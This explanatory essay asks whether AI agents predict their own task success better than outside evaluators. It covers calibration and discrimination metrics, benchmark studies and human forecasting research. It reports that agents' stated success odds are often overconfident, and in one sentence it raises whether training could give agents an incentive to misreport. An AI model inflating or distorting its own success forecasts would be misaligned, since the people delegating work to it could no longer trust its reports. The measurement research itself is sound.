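# Can AI agents forecast their own task success better than outside evaluators can?

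## What is forecast, by whom, and how forecasts are scored

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands, searches the web or edits a database, and chooses each action based on what the earlier ones returned, until it submits a result or uses up its budget. Agents fail often, so anyone who delegates work to one wants to know its odds of success, first to decide whether to delegate at all, and later to decide whether to stop the run or check the result. A user can get those odds from the agent or from an outside evaluator, which may be another model, a statistical predictor or a person. Which of them forecasts better depends heavily on exactly what researchers ask and how they score the answers.

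Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an automatic check that returns pass or fail. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, contains 500 software tasks, each built around a reported problem in a real code repository, and a run passes if the repaired code passes the tests. In τ-bench an agent serves a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built a corpus of runs on τ-bench, where the final state of the database settles the result. A run can therefore end in a fluent, courteous reply and still be a failure. (Agents can also forecast how long a task will take. A duration isn't a yes-or-no outcome, so it needs other measures.)

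### What the probability refers to

A self-forecast of success is a probability given by the model doing the task, and it must be interpreted in light of the information the model had. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) calls this P(IS), for "probability that I succeed", and defines it as the chance that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a task, given an information state. That state may include only the task description and the repository, or it may also include part of a run or a finished patch (a proposed change to the code).

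In principle, each information state has a correct forecast. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) describes it as the fraction of runs that would succeed if the agent were restarted many times from the same point and allowed to finish each time. This fraction can rise or fall as the run goes on. A good forecast drops after a harmful action and rises after a useful discovery, so a forecast isn't bad just because it fluctuates.

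Forecasts made before a run are the hardest to keep free of influence from an attempt at the task. Kaddour and colleagues let their forecasting agent read the repository but not run code or edit files, because an agent that could try a fix might judge its own partial fix. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, faced the same problem with 1,140 short Python tasks. A reasoning model can solve such a task in its hidden reasoning before it gives a forecast, so they set the hidden reasoning budget to zero.

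For forecasts during a run, Barkan and colleagues switched to SWE-bench Verified and asked the model for a probability after each tool call, up to 70 calls. Kaddour and colleagues asked at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run. A forecast made after the run is a guess at what the checker will find. *Last Step Matters* (2026) uses "detection" only for these forecasts and "prediction" for any made earlier.

Asking may itself disturb the run. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) avoids this with a separate read-only query, whose answer never reaches the agent's stopping rule or its choice of tools. (Its question is whether a task is feasible at all, a near relative of whether the agent will succeed.)

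### Three things "self" can mean

The word "self" covers set-ups that differ in ways that matter.

In their multi-step experiment, Barkan and colleagues ask the model the question partway through its work, in the same session, so everything it has read and done is still in its context, the text a model can draw on when it produces its next output.

Kaddour and colleagues use a fresh session of the same model as the forecaster. It has the same weights as the agent (the learned numbers that make up the model), but it starts with an empty context and receives only what the researchers give it. If they give it the complete transcript, a different model reading that transcript is in almost the same position. A fresh session is therefore a good way to test whether being the same model helps with forecasting, but it is poorly suited to testing whether having done the work helps.

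The remaining version is a model fine-tuned on its own results. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had an agent attempt each training task six times and rewarded the confidence it stated at every step according to whether that attempt succeeded. This training stores information about past results in the model's weights, much as fitting a statistical predictor stores it in coefficients. If the model then forecasts better than an outsider who has no record of past results, that information may fully explain the advantage. Training can also change the agent's ability, and therefore the outcomes being forecast. In one text-game environment, Hathidara's agent solved 14.6% of episodes before training and 26.2% after.

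### Who counts as an outsider

People are the obvious outside evaluators, but they are expensive. Barkan and colleagues have no human baseline, and they give cost as the reason for omitting one on their long coding tasks.

A second language model acting as judge is much cheaper. It reads the transcript and gives a verdict, ideally with a probability attached. When Naagarajan and Streif used Mistral-24B as a judge without giving it any examples, it called 99% of the runs failures, so its verdicts could barely distinguish successful runs from failed ones. They therefore scored the probability behind each verdict, which did vary.

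Statistical predictors are usually fitted to a record of a model's past passes and failures. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) call these predictors assessors in *PredictaBoard*. An assessor gives a probability of success on each new task before the model has seen it. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, uses a similar record of test results to estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability, but it cannot estimate the difficulty of a brand-new question from these results alone. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) applies task-level prediction to coding agents, with predictors that use text embeddings (numerical summaries of a text), a language-model judge, or both. Other predictors make their forecasts during a run, using its first few turns.

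Probes are hard to classify as self-forecasts or outside forecasts because an outside model makes the forecast using information from inside the agent. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) fit a probe, a small logistic model, to the agent's internal activations, the numbers its network computes while it works. A probe that forecasts well shows that the information exists in the network, but it doesn't show whether the agent can state it as a probability.

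### Level and order

Forecasts can go wrong in their level or in their order, and the usual measures divide along that line.

Forecasts are calibrated when they match actual success rates, so about 70% of the tasks given a 70% forecast should succeed. Overconfidence is the amount by which the mean forecast exceeds the actual success rate. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration in more detail by grouping forecasts into bins, usually ten of equal width. It is the average absolute gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin.

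AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so changing their values without changing their order doesn't affect it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on metacognition in both humans and models. Researchers who study human metacognition draw the same distinction and call what AUROC measures "sensitivity".

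The Brier score mixes the two. It is the mean of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. Suppose the true chance of success is p and the forecaster gives c. The expected score is then

p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The left-hand term is the uncertainty of the task itself, which no forecaster with the same information can remove. The right-hand term is zero only when c = p, so a forecaster does best by reporting the probability it believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

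In a hypothetical set of ten tasks, an agent completes four. It had forecast a 0.9 probability of success for each of those four and 0.8 for each of the six it failed. An outside evaluator had forecast 0.4 for each of the ten.

| Measure | Agent | Outsider | Agent after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Overconfidence | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
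| Brier score | 0.388 | 0.24 | 0 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent's Brier score is (4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.388, nearly all of it from the six failures. The outsider's is (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.24. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The agent orders all 24 correctly and the outsider ties on every one. (The agent's ECE exceeds its overconfidence because 0.9 was slightly too low for tasks that all succeeded. Overconfidence lets that error cancel against the others, and ECE doesn't.)

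The outsider forecast much better on the Brier score and on calibration, but the agent had a perfect AUROC and the outsider did far worse on that measure. If someone can run only four of the ten tasks, the agent's forecasts identify the four that will succeed, while the outsider's are useless for choosing. But someone who delegates every task with a forecast above 0.5 would delegate all ten based on the agent's forecasts, and six would fail.

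The last column of the table shows why the two kinds of error aren't equally serious. Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the success rate of past tasks that received that forecast. If past results had the same pattern as these ten tasks, 0.9 becomes 1, 0.8 becomes 0, and the agent's Brier score falls to zero. Simply subtracting 0.44 from every forecast lowers the score to 0.194, which is better than the outsider's. Recalibration can't improve the outsider's score in this way, because its average forecast already matches the success rate and its forecasts don't distinguish successes from failures.

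Real agents seldom rank their tasks perfectly by confidence, and recalibration then helps less. Raghu and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidences of one model, Gemma 4 31B, on 201 customer-service tasks. The confidences clustered around 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. They used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated to observed probabilities. AUROC changed by 0.010. The logarithmic score, a proper rule that punishes confident errors far more harshly than Brier does, improved by 5.67 units. Almost all of that gain came from learning the average success rate, since the raw forecasts scored 5.66 units worse than forecasting that average every time, and the recalibrated ones scored only 0.008 better.

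Some real forecasts also resemble the ten-task outsider's. In one of Mammen and colleagues' comparisons, on command-line tasks that the agent solved 22.5% of the time, a recalibrated forecast based on the agent's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.006, by far the best of the four methods. But its AUROC was 0.482, slightly worse than guessing, and its Brier score was 0.175, slightly worse than the 0.174 that a constant forecast of 22.5% would get.

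### Which pairs AUROC compares

When an agent attempts each task several times, AUROC can be high even if the predictor cannot tell a task's successful runs from its failed ones. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with two tasks from the Django web framework, each attempted ten times. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from individual runs could give every attempt its task's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1. The 20 runs include 10 successes and 10 failures, which form 100 success-failure pairs. The predictor orders 81 pairs correctly, gets one wrong and ties on the 18 pairs that come from a single task, for an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5, the level expected from chance.

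The figure over all runs is pooled AUROC. Within-task AUROC compares successful attempts only with failed attempts at the same task. The two are linked by an identity, where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task:

pooled = w × within-task + (1 − w) × cross-task

With two tasks, w is 0.18. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues put it at about 0.0007 for a set of 500 tasks with ten attempts each. At that value, a predictor that went from guessing to perfection within every task would raise its pooled score by less than 0.0004. In practice, pooled AUROC measures whether the forecaster can tell hard tasks from easy ones. On a corpus of 80,036 coding runs, scoring each run by the same model's failure rate on its other attempts at that task gave a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and, by construction, a within-task AUROC of 0.5.

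Hathidara isolates the task-level part directly with between-task AUROC, which replaces each forecast with the mean forecast for its task. All attempts at a task then tie, so only differences between tasks affect the score.

The right measure depends on the decision. Between-task discrimination helps to decide which tasks to give the agent. To decide whether to stop a run in progress, one needs within-task discrimination, because the task's difficulty is by then the same however the run ends.

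When forecasts are made at every step, the step number is a further confound. In Hathidara's tests on ALFWorld, a household text game, the untrained agent solved about 20% of episodes, but only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful episodes because failed runs last longer. If every step is labeled with its run's outcome and the steps are pooled, late steps are overwhelmingly failures. A rule that uses only the step number, scoring earlier steps higher, then reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.740 for the agent's stated confidence. The rule involves no foresight, and over the first three steps its AUROC fell to 0.499, about chance. Hathidara therefore also reports a depth-matched score, which compares attempts at the same task only at the same step.

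Run length is an unreliable proxy for failure. Naagarajan and Streif found that transcript length separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.740 on airline tasks but 0.456 on retail tasks, where failing runs were slightly shorter than successful ones.

### What a fair comparison needs

An agent and an outsider should forecast the same runs of the same tasks, because Brier scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable. A constant forecast at the true success rate scores 0.25 when half the tasks succeed and 0.09 when a tenth do. Pacchiardi and colleagues use a rescaled version, Winkler's score, which is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasting the average success rate, and negative for anything worse than that. Dropping unfinished runs can also change the task set. In an online-shopping benchmark, Raghu and colleagues had 308 usable runs, of which 145 hit the step limit with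 no result. Those runs were about three times as long as the completed ones, so dropping them probably leaves an easier set of tasks. The set also has to be large enough. With 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues' 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.62 ran from 0.50 to 0.75.

Forecasts must also be compared at the same point in a run. In *Last Step Matters*, the confidence that agents stated at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85, while no signal averaged above 0.60 halfway through. An outsider who reviews finished work will therefore beat an agent asked at the midpoint, regardless of which is the better forecaster. Nobody knows where the midpoint of a run is until the run has ended, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues count turns from the start. Short runs then drop out of the later checkpoints. To check whether this affects their results, they follow a fixed group of runs that all last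 at least ten turns.

Giving the agent and the outside evaluator the same information, including past results, is the hardest condition to meet. An evaluator fitted to a hundred earlier outcomes has information that an agent without those results lacks. In *SearchHorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, the agents' raw forecasts had a Brier score of 0.2374, while a regression on observable features, fitted to 120 earlier questions, had a better score of 0.1796. Calibrating the agents' forecasts on the same 120 questions nearly eliminated the gap, improving their score to 0.1797.

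The same results show why every comparison needs a base-rate baseline. Forecasting the overall average success rate for every question scored 0.2145, better than the raw forecasts. Forecasting the average for each kind of question scored 0.1836, which closed most of the gap to the best score. The baseline should be the success rate for the kind of task being forecast. On one kind of question, where the success rate was above 95%, the calibrated forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0579. That looks very good on its own, but forecasting the average for that kind of question scored better, at 0.0387.

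## The case for the agent and the case for the outside evaluator

Giving the agent and the outsider equal information is hard partly because people disagree about which information matters. People who would trust the agent's forecast think the best evidence of whether it will succeed is its plan and the state of its network, while people who would trust an outsider think the best evidence is how similar tasks turned out. This disagreement is older than AI agents, and psychologists have tested both positions on people for decades.

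### What the agent has to go on

An agent's success depends on how well the task suits that particular agent. Two agents with similar overall scores can fail on different tasks, and an evaluator who sees only the task description has to guess which ones. The agent has its plan, everything it has read so far and a list of the tools it can call. Its internal activations may also indicate that a task is hard before it produces any output, and a transcript wouldn't show that. Asking the agent for a forecast takes only one more query to a model that is already running, with no evaluator to build and no past results to collect.

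Much of the hope that agents can forecast their own success comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The models in that study only predicted text and had up to 52 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were short questions, so the work is now of historical interest and is not evidence about current agents. The researchers trained models to estimate P(IK), short for "probability that I know", which is the chance that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it writes an answer.

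Kadavath and colleagues built their training data by sampling 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training set got 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The correct P(IK) is therefore the share of attempts that succeed. Raghu and colleagues use a similar fraction for agents, based on restarted runs. Kadavath and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole model together with a value head, a small extra output that gives a number instead of text, and read that number at the last token of the question.

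On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. With training only on trivia, its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic, 0.687 on writing Python functions, 0.624 on math word problems and 0.606 on story completion. Calibration carried over less well. On story completion, P(IK) was low for almost every question, and its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% every time. Training on four kinds of task, including story completion, cut that Brier score to 0.108 and raised the AUROC on math word problems, which were still not in the training data, to 0.752.

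P(IK) also responded to what was in the context, which matters for an agent whose context changes with every step. For an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame it was 18%. With a Wikipedia article containing the answer placed before the question, it rose to 78%, although the training had used no such articles. (Hints that led to a wrong answer partly fooled the models.)

A model could get a high AUROC just by telling hard questions from easy ones, which an outsider can do as well. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same architecture but different training text. On the 650 test questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On the 826 that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model's forecasts therefore contained some information specific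 to that model, but the average difference was only about six percentage points.

They also trained each model on the other's record of right and wrong answers. B predicted A's results as well as A did, with AUROCs of 0.8631 and 0.8633, but A predicted B's results less well than B did, with 0.8460 against 0.8717. B may simply have been the better predictor. Averaging the two differences cancels out any such general superiority and leaves an advantage of about 0.013 for a model predicting its own results. That is small compared with the 0.35 to 0.37 by which all of these scores exceed chance, so an outsider trained on a model's record can predict its results nearly as well as the model itself.

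The experiment is limited evidence about asking an agent for its odds, partly because the number came from a trained value head rather than a statement in words. Kadavath and colleagues had also tried training models to state a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gains from adding examples on new kinds of task. They also warned that models fine-tuned for a specific purpose wouldn't be as well calibrated, and the models inside today's agents all have such fine-tuning.

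Self-forecasts also have a weakness that better access to the network might not fix. An agent that misreads a bug will plan the wrong fix, and the same misreading can make that fix look right when the agent forecasts its success. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked models to judge finished answers. Models tended to find their own answers plausible, and models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

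### The inside view and the outside view

The best-known argument for the outside evaluator comes from *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993). A forecaster who takes the inside view considers the plan for the case at hand, its steps, and what could go wrong, while one who takes the outside view looks at how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that people strongly tend to see each problem as unique, and that their forecasts are too optimistic because the inside view anchors them on plans and scenarios.

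Plans have this effect because small risks at each step compound. Suppose a plan has ten steps and each is 95% likely to work. Every step looks safe, but if the steps fail independently and the agent can't repair a failure, the plan works only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). A forecaster who knows that six in ten such plans worked before can reach the same 60% without imagining how this one might fail.

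A base rate is only the starting point for the outside view. In a McKinsey Quarterly account, Kahneman compares it to guessing a woman's height when one knows only what city she lives in. The sensible guess is the average for women there, adjusted upward if one learns that her son is the starting center on his school's basketball team. The account also describes a team Kahneman was on, whose forecast for its own project was far too optimistic. A colleague's forecast based on similar teams proved remarkably accurate, but Kahneman calls that accuracy a fluke and doesn't count it as evidence. He claims only that, with a well-chosen reference class, the outside view shows roughly where the answer should lie and can reveal that an inside forecast is far off.

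Choosing the class is the hard part because the same task can belong to the class of all coding tasks, the class of tasks in its repository, and the class of tasks with a one-line description. The agent's success rate may be different in each. *SearchHorizonBench* labels its questions by kind, but a user's own tasks have no such labels.

An outsider also has no plan to defend and nothing to gain from the result. Stakes affect people's forecasts. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people for accurate predictions reduces their optimism about completion times, while paying them to finish quickly increases it. Whether training gives AI agents a comparable incentive to misreport is a separate question. A statistical predictor is the most detached outsider, since it has no plan or stake and relies only on the record of past results.

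### People forecasting their own deadlines

People commit the planning fallacy when they believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested this in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. In their first study, students near the end of an honors thesis predicted they would submit it in 33.9 days on average, but they took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by their own best estimate, and fewer than half finished by the date they had predicted if everything went as badly as it could.

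Students who forecast a longer time still tended to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77 between forecast and result. In the terms used for agents, the forecasts had good order even though their level was badly off.

In another study, students thought aloud while they made their forecasts. Plans for the current project made up 71% of their thoughts, and past experience made up 7%. When Buehler and colleagues set a one-hour computer assignment, students who first described how close to the deadline they usually finished were still too optimistic. Only a group that also described how the new assignment could go the way earlier ones had was not too optimistic on average. That group forecast an average of 7.0 days and took 7.0. But its individual forecasts still missed by 1.9 days on average, about the same as the 1.8 days for students who had no such help. The group averages matched because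 some students had become too pessimistic, which offset the optimism of others.

Buehler and colleagues used the same assignment to compare people doing a task with people observing them. They assigned three observers to each of the 41 students who had made their forecasts without any prompting. All three saw the student's instructions, deadline and forecast. One also saw the thoughts the student had written down while forecasting, another saw how early the student had finished similar work in the past, and the third saw both.

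| | Students | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast (actual: 6.8 days) | 5.5 days | 8.5 days |
| Average size of the error | 1.8 days | 2.7 days |
| Correlation between forecast and result | 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Share who mentioned past performance | 2.4% | 48.0% |

The observers used the record and weren't optimistic, as the case for the outside evaluator would lead us to expect. But they weren't more accurate than the students. They were too pessimistic by slightly more than the students were too optimistic, though the difference in the size of the errors wasn't statistically significant.

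The observers overestimated how long the students would take because they relied on the students' past record. Students had reported that they usually finished about a day before a deadline. With deadlines of one or two weeks, that implies roughly nine days for this assignment, but they finished in under seven. An observer's date was still better for someone who needed a date the student would meet, since about two thirds of the students finished by it, compared with 29.3% who finished by the date they had predicted themselves.

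The observers also saw the students' own forecasts, and the two sets of forecasts correlated at 0.57 to 0.65. At least some of the observers' ability to tell fast finishers from slow ones may therefore have come from the students. The study is closer to a test of outsiders who know the self-forecast than of outsiders working alone.

These students are an imperfect comparison for an AI agent because they remembered their past projects and set them aside. An agent that starts a fresh session usually has no memory of its past results. Giving it the record might help more than reminding people of theirs did, or the agent might set the record aside too.

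### People forecasting their own generosity

Outsiders predict people's generosity much better than people predict their own. In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked people how generous they and their peers would be, then compared both forecasts with what people did. Dunning's *The paradox of knowing* (2013) reports that 83% of students forecast that they would buy a daffodil at a charity flower sale. They forecast that 56% of their peers would buy one, and 43% of students did. Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001) describes another experiment, in which students expected to give away about half of a $5 fee and expected others to give $1.80. The average gift was $1.53. Epley and Dunning think this is partly because people use base rates to predict others but are unwilling to use them to predict themselves.

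These results concern only the level of the forecasts. A forecast that 56% of one's peers will buy a daffodil is quite close to the truth, but it doesn't identify which students will buy one. Dunning also recounts a study of voting that comes closer to testing order. Peers received five pieces of information about a person's view of an election, and their predictions of whether that person would vote were about as accurate as the person's own, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.51.

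The small gap between 0.48 and 0.51 counts against the view that people have a large store of private knowledge about their own future, since five facts were nearly enough to replace that knowledge. But facts about how a person views an election have to come from that person, so these peers, like the observers of the computer assignment, based their predictions partly on what the person had told someone.

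Self-forecasts can also miss the effect of circumstances. In an experiment on helping, a research assistant spilled a box of puzzle pieces. Students forecast that they themselves would be about 90% likely to help, alone or in a group. For others they forecast a drop from 72% to 50% when a group was present. In reality helping fell from 50% to 23%. The students had the size of the effect nearly right for other people and left it out for themselves. (Their forecasts for others were still more than 20 points too high, so the outsider's view wasn't free of optimism.)

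Forecasters aren't automatically overconfident because they are predicting their own actions. Balcetis, Dunning and Miller (2008) found in *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* that people from collectivist cultures predicted their own generosity more accurately than people from individualist cultures did. Overconfidence in one population of forecasters, or in one generation of models, may not carry over to the next.

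### Which traits the self judges better

The psychologist Simine Vazire proposed a model, called self-other knowledge asymmetry, to predict when people judge themselves more accurately than others do and when others judge them better. As she explains in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), people should be better judges of their inner states, such as anxiety, while others who know them well should be better judges of their overt behavior. In her 2010 study, 165 volunteers were rated by themselves, friends and strangers. According to Science 2.0's account of the results, people judged their own anxiety more accurately, their friends were better on intelligence and creativity, and all three groups did equally well on extraversion. Vazire concludes that, overall, people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better.

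The parallel with agents is loose, because rating a trait isn't the same as forecasting an event. Still, predicting whether an agent will complete a task is more like judging ability, where friends did better, than judging anxiety. If the parallel holds, an agent's report that it is undecided between two fixes could be more useful than its estimate of the odds that the chosen fix will work.

### Observers who share the optimism

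In all of these studies, the observers were at least less optimistic than the people they observed. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, looked for the same pattern on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on yes-or-no questions and the market price serves as a probability. They analyzed 6,150 markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. Just before the markets closed, the average price was 49.4%, and 45.0% of the outcomes came true. In markets priced between 20% and 80%, prices were 9.4 percentage points too high. Markets on external events were nearly calibrated, with prices 0.9 points too high.

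The people who set the goals didn't cause the excess in market prices. Almost all the markets opened at a default of 50%, and the excess appeared within a day of trading, even where the person who set the goal never traded. In those markets, observers didn't take the outside view of each other's goals and pushed the price up by 0.7 points on the first day, excluding markets on outcomes the person would not want. In external markets whose creators never traded, where about the same share of outcomes came true, observers took the outside view and pushed the price down by 4.3 points.

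These observers could look up how a person's earlier markets had ended, and prices did follow those records. The average price was 41% for people in the lowest third for past "yes" outcomes and 54% for those in the highest third. But prices were too high in both groups, even though the observers had a play-money incentive to be accurate and no plan of their own.

Chen and colleagues can't explain the overpricing. Observers may have hoped for the same outcome as the person, which would fit the finding that markets on unwanted outcomes, such as falling ill, weren't overpriced. Or they may have had little to go on except the person's stated goal, and treated it as evidence. The explanation matters for AI evaluators because a language model probably doesn't hope the agent will succeed, but one that reads only the agent's plan has as little to go on as those traders may have had.

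The study also contains the best evidence from humans for the agent's side. Trading by the person accounted for 38% of the price movement toward the eventual outcome, while trading by the creators of external markets accounted for 9%. Recalibrating the prices on earlier markets improved their Brier score by only 1.5%, a gain indistinguishable from zero, because the main problem was that the prices separated successes from failures poorly. Chen and colleagues conclude that the person had the missing information.

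That does not prove foresight, though, because the person controls whether the goal is met and usually reports the result.

Nearly half of the person's contribution also came in the last day before the market closed, when the result may have been almost settled. An agent has less control over its result than the person did, since an automatic check decides whether its run passes.

### What each view predicts

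The two views disagree about which forecaster, if either, is more accurate when both have the same transcript and the same past results. The agent's overconfidence alone can't settle this. Nor can the outsider having a better Brier score than the agent's raw forecasts, since recalibrating those forecasts might remove both the overconfidence and the outsider's lead.

| Comparison | If the agent knows best | If an outsider with a record knows best |
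|---|---|---|
| The agent and another model forecast from the same transcript, both recalibrated on the same past results | The agent has the higher AUROC, including within tasks | The other model does at least as well |
| Two models of similar ability forecast tasks that only one of them completes | Each gives clearly higher forecasts to its own successes | Both follow the general difficulty of the task |
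| A statistical predictor gets the agent's forecast as an extra input | Its forecasts of new tasks improve | They barely change |
| The outsider's record grows | The outsider's AUROC levels off below the agent's | It overtakes the agent's |
| The agent gets its own past results | Its level improves and its order hardly changes | Much of its deficit in both disappears |
| A model forecasts from one plan, presented as its own or as another agent's | The label makes no difference | Forecasts are less overconfident when the plan is another agent's |

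The 2022 comparison of models A and B was an early version of the second test, and it slightly favored the agent's side. The human studies bear mostly on the third test. Observers did about as well as the people they observed, but they had usually heard from those people first, so we can't tell how well they would have done otherwise.

On either view, an outsider who sees only the task description should fall further behind the agent as a run goes on, because the agent keeps learning things that the outsider doesn't. If the agent also pulls ahead of an outsider who reads every step, it must be using information that isn't in the transcript, which the case for the outsider doesn't explain. A tie with that outsider would be evidence against the case for the agent, which rests on the claim that doing the task gives the agent information that another model can't get by reading along.

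## The view that both are reading cues: cue-utilization theory

The case for the agent assumes that whoever does a task can observe something about its own chances of success that others have to guess. Many psychologists who study memory doubt that even people can do this. They think people also guess at their own performance, using cues that usually accompany success, and forecast well only when those cues are good. Koriat (1997) set out this view, called cue-utilization theory, in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, for the task of memorizing word pairs. If the theory also holds for AI agents, an agent and an outside evaluator may have different cues and weigh them differently, but neither can observe the agent's chances directly.

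### Inferring what one knows

In Koriat's experiments, students studied pairs of words such as cow and milk. After each pair, they stated the chance, from 0% to 100%, that they would recall the second word when they saw the first. They then took a test, so each forecast, which psychologists call a judgment of learning, has a pass-or-fail outcome, as an agent's forecast of success does.

On the direct-access view, studying a pair leaves a memory trace, and the student forecasts recall by reading the strength of that trace. This would explain why the forecasts are fairly accurate, since the same trace produces both the forecast and the recall. It also implies that anything that improves recall should raise forecasts by about as much.

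Koriat argues instead that students infer their chances of recalling a word pair from cues, which he sorts into three classes. Intrinsic cues are features of the material that seem to show how hard it is, such as whether the two words are related. Extrinsic cues are the conditions of study (how often a pair appears and for how long) and what the student does to learn the pair, such as forming a mental picture that links the words. Mnemonic cues come from the student's processing, and include how easily the student reads the pair, how quickly the answer comes to mind, and whether the last attempt to recall it worked.

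Intrinsic and extrinsic cues can work through an explicit belief, for instance that people remember what they have seen twice. Mnemonic cues mostly work through a feeling of ease, without deliberate reasoning. They are often the best cues because they reflect the effects of the other two. For example, a pair comes to mind faster if it is related or if the student has seen it three times.

None of this guarantees accuracy. In *Metamemory*, Dunlosky and Thiede likewise conclude from research on memory judgments that accuracy depends on how diagnostic the cues are.

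### What happened when students studied more

Koriat tested the two views by giving students more study and checking whether their forecasts rose as much as their recall. In one experiment, 16 students studied the same 50 pairs twice, and recall rose by 30 percentage points while forecasts rose by only 16. In another, showing a pair for eight seconds instead of two raised recall by 10 points and forecasts by 4. Forecasts did respond strongly to how hard the pairs looked. In the first experiment, recall was 29 points higher for easy pairs than for hard ones, and forecasts were 35 points higher. This pattern counts against direct access, which implies that a stronger memory trace should raise forecasts regardless of what strengthened it.

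More study made the level of the forecasts worse but improved their order. Koriat had 24 students go through another list of 70 pairs four times. He measured order with the gamma correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and, if there are no ties, equals twice the AUROC minus one. Gamma rose from 0.66 in the first round to 0.89 in the fourth. Meanwhile, the correlation between the forecasts and the relatedness of the words fell from 0.93 to 0.73. Koriat proposed that the students began with a theory about which pairs are hard and came to rely more on cues from their own experience of each pair.

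He then replaced each student's forecasts with those of another student who had studied the same list. In the first round this made almost no difference, with a gamma of 0.63 for the other student's forecasts and 0.66 for the student's own. By the fourth round, gamma was 0.58 for the other student's forecasts and 0.89 for the student's own.

This supports the agent's side less strongly than it seems to, because the other student had never watched the first one study or seen any test results. Koriat suggests that the later forecasts may reflect privileged personal knowledge, but from the second round on, students' forecasts matched their results on the previous test (0.94) better than their results on the next one (0.84). An observer with a list of the pairs a student had already recalled would have had much of the same information. In an analysis that split each student's forecasts at the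 median, success on the third test predicted success on the fourth with a gamma of 0.867, compared with 0.968 for the student's own forecasts. So students had a better cue about their own performance than the other students did, but much of it was private only because the others had not been shown the earlier test results.

### Matching weights to validities

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model makes this idea quantitative. A judge can't see the outcome directly and must infer it from a set of cues, which serve as the lens. A cue's validity is how strongly it is related to the outcome, and its utilization is how strongly the judgment depends on it. Judgments are accurate when the cues are informative and the judge relies most on the most valid ones. *Using the lens model to analyze metacognitive judgments of learning* (Bröder and Undorf, 2019) applies the model to the kind of forecast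 Koriat studied.

Suppose a coding agent receives four kinds of task in equal numbers. The tasks differ in whether the agent can reproduce the reported bug, which affects its chance of success a lot, and in whether the bug report is well written, which affects it a little. The agent and an outsider know only these two facts about each task.

| Bug reproduces | Report well written | Success rate | Agent's forecast | Outsider's forecast |
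|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Yes | No | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| No | Yes | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| No | No | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both forecasters use the same four numbers and are overconfident by 0.10 on average. But a well-written report raises the agent's forecast by 0.30, while a reproducible bug raises it by only 0.10. For the outsider, these two increases are swapped.

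Expressed as correlations with the outcome, the validities are 0.5 for reproducing the bug and 0.1 for good writing. The agent's utilizations of those cues are 0.32 and 0.95, and the outsider's are 0.95 and 0.32. Because the two cues are uncorrelated and the forecasts depend on nothing else, we can multiply each validity by its utilization and add the products to get the correlation between forecasts and outcomes:

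agent: 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.25

outsider: 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.32 ≈ 0.51

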